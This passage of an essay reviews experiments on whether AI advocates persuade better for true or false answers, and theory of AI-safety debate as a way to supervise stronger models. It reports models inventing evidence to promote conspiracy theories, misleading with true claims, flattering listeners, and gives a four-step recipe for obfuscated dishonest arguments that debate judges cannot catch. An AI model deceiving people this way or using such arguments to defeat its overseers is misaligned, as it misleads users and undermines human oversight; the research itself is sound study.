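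It is hard to say which of these claims persuaded people, but Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence that the false ones were no more persuasive than the true ones. When they told one model to make information up, its claims became less accurate and it was no more persuasive. Set-ups with more false claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers took the total number of claims into account. An invented statistic seems to persuade people about as well as a real one. If so, we can't count on listeners to notice the difference, but an advocate with enough real facts has little to gain by lying.

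These experiments can't measure a truth advantage, because there is no agreed way to check which side of a political issue is right. Whether an advocate's figures are accurate doesn't settle whether the policy is good. *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) came closer to a symmetry test with elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. It randomly assigned voters to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Chatbots on both sides shifted support towards their candidate, although those arguing for the more right-wing candidate made more false claims in all three countries.

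In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the people AI beat included a group of elite debaters, four of them world champions. Covert persuasion may be weaker, judging by the field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

### Arguing people into conspiracy theories and out of them

In the conspiracy experiments mentioned earlier, we do know roughly which side is true, because most of the theories are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate how likely it was to be true from 0 to 100. They kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly assigned each to an AI system that argued for or against the theory. A fact-check classed 91% of the theories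 as false and only 2% as true, so debunking almost always meant arguing for the truth. In most of the experiments, the instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence whichever side it argued.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Belief in the conspiracy theory rose by 13.6 points when the AI promoted it and fell by 12.1 points when the AI debunked it. The difference could easily be due to chance, and the margin of error allows for an average advantage of at most about one point for debunking. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards, and the results were similar: belief rose by 11.9 points and fell by 12.9. Despite the safeguards, the model promoted conspiracy theories 97% of the time when the researchers told it to.

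One participant in the second experiment was 49% confident that the government was spreading chemtrails to control people's behaviour. GPT-4o agreed and supplied invented evidence. The participant's confidence rose to 99%, and they wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. The researchers then revealed that the AI might have lied, and an AI rebutted the false claims in a second conversation, after which the participant's confidence fell to 10%.

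This was an extreme case, but the corrections worked well in general. In the first experiment they lowered belief by 19 points, leaving people about 6 points more sceptical than at the start. This does not establish that truth has an advantage, because the correction came last and included an admission that the previous speaker had probably been lying.

In the first experiment, people who heard the AI argue for a theory also thought better of the AI than people who heard it debunk one. They rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8, and said it had told them more they hadn't heard before. This finding looks fragile, because listeners rated the debunking AI slightly higher when the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only the conversations in which the AI argued for its assigned side.

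The averages don't show that large shifts in belief were more common when the AI argued for the truth. Debunking moved 16% of people by 40 points or more, but promotion moved only 7% that far. Promotion tended to persuade many people that a theory might have something in it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to give the theory up. If you started with even odds on whether an AI system was arguing for the truth, then learned that it had moved someone by at least 40 points, the likelihood ratio of 16/7, or about 2.3, would make you 70% confident that it was. The scale could explain part of this difference. The average participant started at 55, so a 40-point rise would have taken them to 95, almost the top, while a 40-point fall would have left them at 15. But the last experiment, with four other models, found the same pattern.

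### Making the AI use only accurate claims

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking was about as effective as before, at 11 points, but promotion fell to 4.6 points. The table compares these results with those from the other set-ups, all of which allowed the AI to lie. The last column gives the share of the AI's claims supporting the conspiracy theory that were false.

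| AI system | Rise in belief when promoting | Fall in belief when debunking | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o with the accuracy rule | 4.6 | 11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82% |

The accuracy rule seems to have worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations where GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really argue for it. It often began laying out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was between 7 and 8 points, about 64% of the effect of ordinary GPT-4o. This fits dkl9's view that a clever arguer who has to work with real evidence has trouble making a convincing case for many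 false claims.

The comparison is a little weaker than it looks, because the researchers recruited the third group separately and did not register the analysis in advance. Its members were also about 11 years younger on average, although age did not predict how easily the AI could persuade people.

Seven or eight points is still a lot for a false theory supported only by accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to mislead. An AI system can pick out the suspicious details and leave out the context that explains them. In the first two experiments, belief in the theories rose by about 11 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where most of the claims were right.

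The bottom three rows come from the fourth experiment, which used newer models and again allowed them to lie. Gemini made the largest share of false claims but was the least persuasive of the three when promoting theories, while Claude made the smallest share and was the most persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the finding that false claims give no special advantage in persuading people.

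A fourth model in that experiment, GPT-5.2, mostly refused when the researchers told it to promote a theory. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of those conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. Because GPT-5.2 was choosing its own side, the huge truth advantage it would show on a symmetry test would reflect *q*, the chance that a speaker picks the true side, more than any difference between *a* and *b*. A developer who trains a model to refuse one side of a question will produce the same asymmetry whether or not the developer is right.

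In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people who would probably post in support of the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. After promotion, the share who would post in support rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok and 4 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. Counting only conversations in which the AI argued for its assigned side, debunking shifted posts about three times as much as promotion did.

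This gap appeared even though debunking and promotion had changed private beliefs by similar amounts. The researchers suggest that people are more careful about what they share, partly because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. If so, the advantage may go to whichever view is safer to express, and someone persuaded of an unpopular truth by an AI system might be just as reluctant to share it.

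### Right and wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

Conspiracy theories have another drawback as test material, because the true side is nearly always the official one. The puzzles that Jones and colleagues used have no official side. One asks what happens to the water level in a swimming pool if you take a rock out of a canoe floating in the pool and drop it into the water (the level goes down). Each participant discussed five puzzles with an AI advocate that was allowed to lie. The advocate was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth.

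In the first experiment, each participant ended by discussing a question they had been very unsure about, and the AI always argued against their answer to it. The AI persuaded 76% of them when it argued for the right answer and 82% when it argued for the wrong one, but the difference was not significant.

The fourth experiment used questions on which participants were about 90% confident, and in some conversations another participant took the place of the AI. On the last question, the AI succeeded 78% of the time when its answer was true and 63% when it was false. The corresponding rates for human advocates were 65% and 33%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.2 for the AI and 2.0 for the humans.

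The researchers chose the questions so that participants had originally been right about half the time, which makes even odds the right starting point. If all you know is that the AI persuaded someone, its answer has a 55% chance of being true, compared with 66% for a human advocate. If the advocate failed to persuade, the chance is 37% for the AI's answer and 34% for the human's. For both kinds of advocate, the outcome of the conversation is rather weak evidence, given that the questions had definite answers.

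The AI had a smaller truth advantage than people in the experiment, but the sample was too small to establish a real difference. There were 140 final conversations with the AI and 123 with humans, and a difference at least this large would turn up about 27% of the time if both had the same truth advantage. The AI's own advantage narrowly missed statistical significance.

Part of the human advantage may come from people being bad at defending things they don't believe. The human advocates had answered the same questions before the researchers assigned them a side. When they argued against their original answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their original answer, the rates were much closer, at 56% and 43%.

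An AI system could have a similar bias. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 could answer the questions correctly when nobody told them what to argue, so the true side was usually also the side they would have picked. Their advantage when arguing for the truth could therefore come from favouring their own opinion, as in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*. The human results, however, give some reason to think that truth itself helps, since people who had originally got a question wrong argued for the right answer about as successfully as people who had got it right.

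### What the listener already knows

To find out why the true side did better in the fourth experiment than in the first, Jones and colleagues pooled 677 AI conversations from all four experiments. Overall, the AI persuaded 81% of listeners with true answers and 71% with false ones, but the gap depended heavily on how confident listeners had been in their own answers. It was about 1 percentage point for listeners who were 50% confident and about 17 points for those who were 90% confident.

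Confidence made people harder to persuade mainly when they were already right. The AI persuaded about 82% of them to abandon the right answer when they were 50% confident, but 60% when they were 90% confident. Among people with the wrong answer, its success rate fell only from 83% to 77% over the same range. Participants got 45% of the questions wrong even when they were at least 90% sure. But a confident person with the right answer presumably often had a good reason for it, which is harder to argue away than a bad one.

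The argument itself also mattered. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a message from the AI claiming which answer was correct, with no reasons and no chance to reply. These messages persuaded 25% of people when they were true and 32% when they were false. In conversations about the same kinds of questions, the AI succeeded 81% of the time with true answers and 48% with false ones. If the true answers had simply looked more plausible, the true messages should have done better too. The conversations seem to have exposed weaknesses in the false answers. However, in this part of the experiment the AI argued only for true answers with some participants and only for false answers with others, so it is hard to separate the effect of an answer's truth from the effect of earlier conversations.

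The conversations also contained much better evidence than listeners used. The AI made at least one false statement in 94% of the conversations in which it defended a false answer, but in only 7% of those in which it defended a true one. If you could reliably spot false statements, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of about 13 in favour of the AI's answer being false, and should raise your confidence that it was false from 50% to 93%. In the fourth experiment, simply being persuaded should raise your confidence in the AI's answer from 50% to only 55%.

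A listener who doesn't know the subject can't easily carry out this check. One puzzle asks which is smoother, a billiard ball or an exact scale model of the Earth of the same size. When GPT-5 argued for the correct answer, it often got the height of Mount Everest wrong by a large factor. Human advocates did much worse, making false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they defended the truth. One said that Everest isn't even a mile tall. The check would also be far less useful against an AI system that misleads people with accurate claims, as GPT-4o did with conspiracy theories.

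The AI sometimes conceded when it had to defend a false answer. In one puzzle, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, and the question is when the jar was half full. The answer is day 9, and the AI conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue for day 5. Across all the puzzles, it conceded in 8% of conversations in which it defended a false answer, but in only one of the 1,467 in which it defended a true one. Excluding the conversations in which the AI conceded narrows the overall gap from 81% against 71% to 81% against 73%, and the remaining gap falls just short of statistical significance.

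GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, although the researchers had dropped the sourdough puzzle by then. This source of the truth advantage may disappear as AI systems get better at following instructions, unless developers train them to refuse, as GPT-5.2 refused to promote conspiracy theories.

Participants learned to distrust an AI that kept giving them wrong answers, but only when the researchers told them the right answers afterwards. In the second experiment, where the researchers didn't tell them, an AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 89% of people, compared with 90% for one that had been right four times in a row. In the third experiment, where participants learned the right answer after each conversation, the figures were 21% and 67%.

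### Why the studies disagree

An earlier study found a much larger truth advantage than the puzzle experiments did. In *When Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had people take a ten-question quiz while either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer them towards an assigned answer. The researchers paid quiz takers for right answers and human advocates for successful persuasion. People chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it was true and 45.7% when it was false. For human advocates, the figures were 85.1% and 35.4%.

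Those figures overstate the advantage of arguing for the truth, because many of the quiz takers would have picked the right answer anyway. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised that by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. On this measure, Claude seems to have been slightly better at misleading people than at helping them.

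But this measure is biased against true answers. If 70 out of 100 people would get a question right on their own, Claude can correct at most 30 people but can mislead up to 70. Assuming nobody moved away from the side Claude argued for, it persuaded about 41% of the people it could have corrected and about 22% of those it could have misled, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.9. The same calculation for the human advocates gives 26% and 11%, and a ratio of about 2.4. Costello and colleagues largely avoided this problem by choosing people near the middle of the scale, who had roughly as far to move in either direction.

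The table compares the puzzles with the quiz. The puzzle figures include only listeners who initially disagreed with the advocate, and the quiz figures come from the rough calculation above.

| Task and advocate | Where listeners started | Success with true answers | Success with false answers | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, GPT-4.5, last question | 21% confident in their answer | 76% | 82% | 0.9 |
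| Puzzles, GPT-4.5, first question | Over 90% confident | 84% | 57% | 1.5 |
| Puzzles, GPT-5, last question | 90% confident | 78% | 63% | 1.2 |
| Puzzles, humans, last question | 90% confident | 65% | 33% | 2.0 |
| Quiz, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% right on their own | 41% | 22% | 1.9 |
| Quiz, humans | 70% right on their own | 26% | 11% | 2.4 |

Listeners' prior knowledge probably explains much of this. The quiz takers could answer 70% of the questions correctly on their own, while the puzzle solvers did no better than guessing. The people in the conspiracy experiments were selected because they were unsure, and on average the AI was no more persuasive with them when it argued for the truth. The results for confident and unconfident puzzle solvers also support this explanation.

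The choice of puzzles may also have made the truth unusually hard to argue for. Jones and colleagues picked questions that people tend to get wrong, and in some of them the right answer sounds absurd, so a listener's common sense favors the wrong one. For example, one question asks whether 0.999 recurring is equal to 1. It is, but the AI had more trouble defending that answer than the false one.

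Payment could also matter, since only the quiz takers earned more for being right. Neither study tested the effect of paying people, but the puzzle experiments found that people who said they disliked difficult thinking were easier to persuade. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. If effort protects people better than expertise does, paying them to be careful might increase the truth advantage.

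The advantage of arguing for the truth may shrink as advocates become more skilled. In the quiz, Claude beat the human advocates by 3.5 percentage points when arguing for true answers and by 10.3 points when arguing for false ones. People already chose the human advocates' true answers 85% of the time, so Claude had little room to improve there and much more on the false side. This is expected from the arithmetic in the last section, since *b* can catch up with *a* as an advocate improves. The puzzle results point the same way, but too weakly to settle the question.

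Some of Claude's extra success seems to have come from its style. Liu and colleagues found that it used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the human advocates did, and that people agreed more often with advocates who used them. In the puzzle experiments, an AI that flattered the listener in its first message was more likely to succeed. Neither study shows that the wording caused the success, but an advocate can sound certain and flatter the listener on either side of a question.

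The studies also had different results on whether people learn from catching an AI in a mistake. Over the ten quiz questions, people's willingness to accept Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their willingness to accept its right answers barely fell. People who stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it were also less likely to follow its later advice. They may simply have been stubborn, but the puzzle solvers showed no similar pattern unless the researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, they trusted the AI just as much on the last question, even after resisting some of its false answers.

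Before the conversations, the puzzle solvers were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their answers. People mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, so they will often be like the least confident puzzle solvers, whom the AI persuaded of wrong answers at least as easily as right ones.

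## Why might the true side win an argument between equals?

In most of the experiments described so far, one advocate talked to one listener and nobody argued back. The true side may do better when both sides have equally good advocates. Aristotle says in the *Rhetoric* that what is true and just is naturally stronger than its opposite, so when a court reaches the wrong verdict, the speakers on the right side must have argued badly. He thought that the facts do not support opposite views equally well and that people have a natural ability to recognise the truth. He also wanted speakers to learn to argue both sides, but only so that they could see where the truth lay and refute an opponent who argued unfairly.

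John Stuart Mill was less hopeful, and in *On Liberty* (1859) he calls it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. He says the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities put it down each time. In his view, a true opinion has only one real advantage, which is that people will keep rediscovering it until it reappears at a time when it can survive.

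Mill is writing about persecution, which silences one side, so he does not contradict Aristotle about arguments between equals. Neither explains step by step how a false case loses to a true one. Economists and computer scientists have since worked this out for some simplified arguments, but their proofs rest on demanding assumptions.

### Evidence that an advocate can hide but not forge

Suppose a woman is selling a used car that will last another nine, six or three years. She has a mechanic's report that proves which. She can show the report or keep it to herself, but she can't forge it. Buyers know that she has a report, think the three possibilities equally likely, and will pay more for a car that lasts longer.

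If every seller kept quiet, buyers would expect an average car, with six years left. The seller of a car with nine years left can do better by showing her report, so she does. Buyers then realise that a silent seller doesn't have a nine-year car, and expect four and a half years from anyone who says nothing. So the seller of a six-year car shows her report too. Only sellers of three-year cars still have a reason to keep quiet, so buyers know that a silent seller's car has three years left.

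Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a general version of this. In his model, a salesman has many pieces of data and can be as vague as he likes about them, but he can't say anything false. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman withholds is bad for the product, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything that matters. A sceptical listener can therefore get the truth from a biased advocate even when no opponent is present.

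But the buyer has to know what the seller could have shown. Suppose half of all sellers never had their car inspected, and buyers can't tell which ones. A seller whose report says the car will last only three years can keep quiet and pass for one of them. Three-quarters of the silent sellers really have no report, and their cars will last six years on average, while the other quarter are hiding a car that will last three. Buyers should therefore expect a silent seller's car to last five and a quarter years, which is much longer than the hidden three-year cars will last. Milgrom recognised this limit, and said that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

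He also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. If the seller has scores out of 10 from ten tests, and the buyer has time to look at three, the seller will show the best three. The buyer should then assume that the other seven are no better than the worst of those. If the three scores are 6, 5 and 5, the buyer has learned a lot, because none of the others can be above 5. If they are 9, 8 and 8, the buyer has learned less, because the others could be anything up to 8.

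### Opponents with opposite interests

A listener may not need to be as suspicious when the speaker has an opponent. Suppose a rival dealer has a copy of the mechanic's report and wants the buyer to walk away. The buyer is naive and assumes any car will last six years unless told otherwise. If the car will last nine years, the seller shows the report, and if it will last three, the rival does. If it will last six, the buyer is already right. In all three cases, the buyer ends up with the truth without having to be suspicious of anyone.

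Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, found that when competing advocates' interests are sufficiently opposed, a listener needs less scepticism or prior knowledge to reach the truth. Otherwise, competition is not generally enough for an unsophisticated listener. For example, two tobacco companies may compete for customers, but neither will tell them that smoking causes cancer. According to the Wikipedia article *Paul Milgrom*, both sides must also be equally well informed and able to produce the evidence that proves the truth.

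Adding advocates can leave a listener knowing less, even when each advocate has evidence to show. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, studied advocates who have to pay to disclose what they know, as when a company has to commission a study or hire a lawyer. When one of them discloses more, the others have less reason to pay to disclose what they know.

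All these results require evidence that the listener can check. Economists call a conversation without such evidence cheap talk. If the seller has no report and just tells buyers how long the car will last, she will say nine years whatever the truth is. Buyers learn nothing from this, even if a rival dealer tells them three. Cheap talk can be informative when the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. A friend who thinks you worry too much about cars might exaggerate a little, but would probably still warn you off a wreck. In a symmetry test the experimenter assigns the advocate's side, so the listener can't count on a shared interest.

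Whether evidence can be checked depends partly on the listener. A physicist could have caught many of the AI's false statements in the puzzle experiments, but most participants could hardly check them.

### Narrowing a dispute to one small step

The used-car buyer can understand the mechanic's report, but the whole case for a claim is often too long or too technical for the judge to follow. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) looked for a way to supervise AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. They suggested that a judge who can't follow the whole case might still reach the right verdict by watching two AI systems argue about it. Their central conjecture is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

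In one of their examples, two advocates, Alice and Bob, advise someone on a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each advocate attacks the weakest point in what the other has just said, so they never compare beaches or hotel prices. An advocate who changes the subject, say by recommending Hawaii, loses. The debate therefore follows one line of argument out of a huge number of possible ones, and if both advocates are good enough, the judge can treat the end of that line as evidence about all the others.

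Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about counting prime numbers, which shows more clearly why a liar gets caught. There are 172 primes below 1,024, but suppose Alice says there are 173. The judge won't count them, so Alice has to say how many are below 512 and how many are above. The true figures are 97 and 75. Hers have to add up to 173, so at least one must be wrong. Say she answers 97 and 76.

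Bob disputes the 76. Alice now has to split the numbers from 512 to 1,023 in the same way, at 768. The true figures are 38 and 37, but she says 38 and 38. Bob disputes the second 38. Each round halves the range, so after ten rounds it contains a single number, perhaps 1,001, and Alice has to say it is prime. The judge divides it by 7, gets exactly 143, and declares Bob the winner.

If Alice had said 172 at the start, Bob could have disputed any half and found no error. The judge only has to add pairs of numbers and test one number at the end. Doubling the range adds only one round, so the debate stays short as the question grows. Counting the primes of up to 100 digits would take about 330 rounds.

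In this proposal, the advocates choose what to argue for and may both defend the same answer, but in a persuasion symmetry test, one advocate has to defend the false side. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, that advocate should usually lose, and the test should show a truth advantage.

### What a weak judge can decide in principle

Irving and colleagues compare these debates to results in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast computer program, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Such a judge working alone can answer only the questions in a class called P.

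If a single advocate may offer the judge a proof, the judge can also settle questions whose solutions are quick to check, even if finding a solution would take far too long. For example, filling in an enormous Sudoku may be very hard, but checking a completed one is easy. The class of such questions is called NP. A consultancy with a checkable proof is therefore already more powerful than the judge alone.

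With two advocates, the judge can settle whether a proposal survives every possible objection. Each further round lets the judge settle questions with another layer, such as whether every objection has a reply that survives all further objections. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, the judge can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of questions that a computer could answer with a modest amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than P.

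One question of this kind is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A judge working alone would have to consider more games than anyone could ever play. But if two perfect players take opposite sides of the question and play a single game, the judge only needs to check that they follow the rules and count the score at the end, because the winner's side is the true one.

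Cross-examination makes the judge more powerful still. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe a rule that saves a copy of an AI advocate whenever it makes a statement. The opponent can later question the copy, which doesn't know what has been said since. A dishonest advocate that keeps a statement vague, planning to decide later what it meant, risks contradicting its copy. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), cross-examination expands the class of questions the judge can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes questions whose proofs are far too long for the judge to read.

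These results assume that the advocates play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. In the prime-counting debate, Bob always knew which half contained the mistake. But nobody knows a practical way to count all the primes of up to 100 digits, and if Bob can't count them, he will have to guess which half is wrong.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they tested debate on physics questions with human advocates and judges. They found that a dishonest advocate could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

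They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians made by multiplying two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is so hard that much of the world's encryption has relied on problems like it. Suppose a dishonest advocate claims that RSA-2048 is prime, arguing that it has no factor below some number X and none above it. The honest advocate knows that one of these statements is false, but would have to find the factors to say which one, and to keep doing so as the dishonest advocate divides the range again and again.

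Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would fool a judge, because the honest advocate could explain that the test is easy to verify and the factors are hard to find. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which looked much like honest ones. They give a recipe for making them:

1. Choose a claim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if your answer is wrong.
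2. Make sure that the claim sounds like something an honest person would say, and that it would really help your case.
3. Argue that it is true and that your answer follows from it.
4. Defend that claim in the same way, and keep going.

After enough repetitions, either your answer is true or you have collected many false claims that support it. You may not know which of them are false, so even reading your mind would not help your opponent find the mistake.

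The judge then sees a long argument. One advocate says it is probably sound, and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge can see the same thing when the argument is honest and a dishonest opponent insists that it contains a mistake. Honest arguments in these debates were also long. Barnes and Christiano mapped parts of two, and each already had about 30 claims with less than half the argument laid out. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single small claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably asking too much.

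Whether the opponent can find the flaw in an argument makes a great difference. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. If the opponent knows which one, he can lead the judge to it in ten rounds of halving the argument. If he doesn't, the judge can do no better than check steps at random, and would have to check 500 to have an even chance of finding the false one.

Random checks work much better when a few mistakes can't bring down the conclusion. If the conclusion could be false only when at least 200 of the 1,000 steps were false, ten random checks of an argument for a false conclusion would find a false step at least 89% of the time, and the judge wouldn't need an opposing debater. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proves that someone questioning a single AI system can keep the risk of accepting a false claim below a chosen level.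 The questioner must know how likely each check is to expose a false claim, whatever the AI says. In the paper's example, an AI claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, and the organiser compares randomly chosen entries with fixed records of speakers and rooms.

Extra checks can also lead a judge to reject sound arguments, because people make mistakes when they check. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 2% of sound steps and rejects an argument as soon as one step fails. After 50 checks, that judge would have rejected 64% of sound arguments.

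Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the advocates have limited computing power, the judge can trust little beyond what the advocates could have verified step by step. This excludes much real expertise. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients may be justifiably 90% sure of a diagnosis but unable to turn that experience into an argument a layperson could check. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that an AI system trained with debate is safe to use. That argument requires, among other things, a form of debate without this problem.

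### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw in an argument. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to these claims and to various combinations of them. Alice then picks a claim she thinks Bob has misjudged and says whether his probability is too high or too low. She breaks that claim into smaller ones, and they continue until they reach something the judge can decide directly.

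In each round, Alice predicts the direction in which Bob's new estimates will be inconsistent with his previous one. She gains points if she is right and loses points if they are inconsistent in the other direction. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces Bob's new estimates. Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and the stakes rise each round, so an advocate who lies early and is caught late still loses points overall.

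Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten statements, and the claim holds only if all ten are true. Exactly one is false, and neither she nor her opponent Bob knows which. In an ordinary debate Bob would have to guess which one. Here he can say that each statement has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false, so the claim fails. If Alice picks a statement and says that Bob's probability is too low, she has a 90% chance of gaining 0.1 points and a 10% chance of losing 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. The same is true if she says it is too high.

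Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't profitably challenge, without needing vastly more computing power than she has. The result holds on average across many questions, and only if Alice breaks each claim into a small number of parts, because Bob's work grows very quickly with that number.

But suppose Alice is honest and all ten of her statements are true, and Bob again says that each has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one is false. He has completely dismissed a true claim, but he is off by only ten percentage points on each statement, so she has little to gain from challenging any of them. An honest Alice can be sure of winning only if her argument is what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stable, meaning that small errors about the parts can't produce a large error about the whole.

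They measure this with a number, ρ (rho). Bob's error about the conclusion can be at most ρ times his largest error about any part. For the ten statements, ρ is 10, so errors of 10 percentage points can add up to 100. Now suppose Alice claims that most studies of a drug found it effective, and two-thirds of them did. To reverse that conclusion, someone would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies. So ρ is 4, and errors of 10 percentage points about the individual studies can shift the conclusion by at most 40.

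A lower ρ also makes it easier to train AI systems in this way, because getting a useful signal takes roughly ρⁿ debates for an argument with n levels. With five levels, that is about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4 and 100,000 when ρ is 10. If each level has ten statements, needing 100,000 debates is no better than choosing a statement at random at each level.

The proof also requires an honest Alice to know whether each of her smaller claims is true. It doesn't require stability to stop a dishonest Alice, who will do badly on average whatever argument she uses. The method therefore won't reward false claims, but it may reject true ones that only a delicate argument can support, such as a long mathematical proof that one bad step can ruin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that computers could check the mathematical parts of a debate, leaving this method for claims that rest on many pieces of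 imperfect evidence.

The original version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found it and fixed it in a later revision.

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a blog post about the original version. She praised the mathematics but said it does not solve the examples she and Christiano had given. They had asked how to tell honest arguments of a certain kind from dishonest ones, and she pointed out that anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. This seems right, although an advocate who knows that fragile arguments will lose has a reason to look for sturdier ones. Barnes thought the honest advocates in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence.

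The judge then has to know that the evidence is independent, which Brown-Cohen and Irving raise as an open problem. If five newspapers all copied one press release, a single mistake in it could make all five wrong, even though they look like five separate pieces of evidence.

### The judge and the opponent

Each of these debates ends with a judge deciding a small question, and judges make mistakes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out in a majority vote, as with the independent newspaper columnists. But if all the judges share a bias, adding more of them makes the wrong answer look more certain.

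Irving and colleagues worry particularly about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. An advocate who knows about such a bias can steer the debate towards a question the judge will get wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls systematic human error a major problem for debate, and has asked researchers to look for versions of debate in which the estimator can stop the prover from exploiting those errors.

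Irving and colleagues suggest asking judges for their opinion after every few statements. If the judge is still changing sides at the end, as Scott Alexander did with each new rebuttal of Velikovsky, the debate has not resolved the question. A stable opinion is less informative, because a biased judge may settle quickly on the wrong answer.

The opponent also has to be skilled enough to expose lies. If Alice is much stronger than Bob, she may be able to tell lies that he can't refute. Using the same AI model for both sides makes them equally skilled. Irving and colleagues suggest also letting each advocate see the other's internal calculations, so that Alice can't hide that she is lying. But two copies of a model will usually share the same mistaken beliefs, which neither will challenge.

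An opponent must also know something the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic helped an AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said.

Not every result needs every condition, since Milgrom's sceptical buyer needs no opponent at all. But for the true side to win reliably when the whole case is too much for the judge to check, the theory asks for four things, and it is far from clear that moral questions can supply them:

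- evidence that the judge can check, or at least a final step that the judge can
- a claim that breaks into smaller parts, preferably so that one mistake can't overturn the conclusion
- a judge whose mistakes don't all lean the same way
- an opponent as skilled and well informed as the advocate it faces

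## Does the true side win when AI systems debate?

When two copies of an AI model debate a question with an answer key, the copy defending the true answer usually wins more often. Its advantage has ranged from very large to almost none, depending on who judges and what the judge can check.

A debate between two copies of one model is already a symmetry test. If the judge picks the true answer in 76% of debates, the model wins 76% of the time when it argues the true side and 24% when it argues the false side. Its truth advantage is 52 percentage points, and the likelihood ratio is 76/24, or about 3. For a consultancy in which the advocate argues each side equally often, you can also find the truth advantage by doubling the judge's percentage accuracy and subtracting 100. Judges may already know some of the answers, though, so researchers also need to measure their accuracy without any arguments.

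### When only the debaters have read the story

In the first experiments, people debated the answers to questions from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. The debates lasted one or two turns and did not make the judges significantly more accurate. A later experiment succeeded with skilled human debaters but failed when GPT-4 replaced them.

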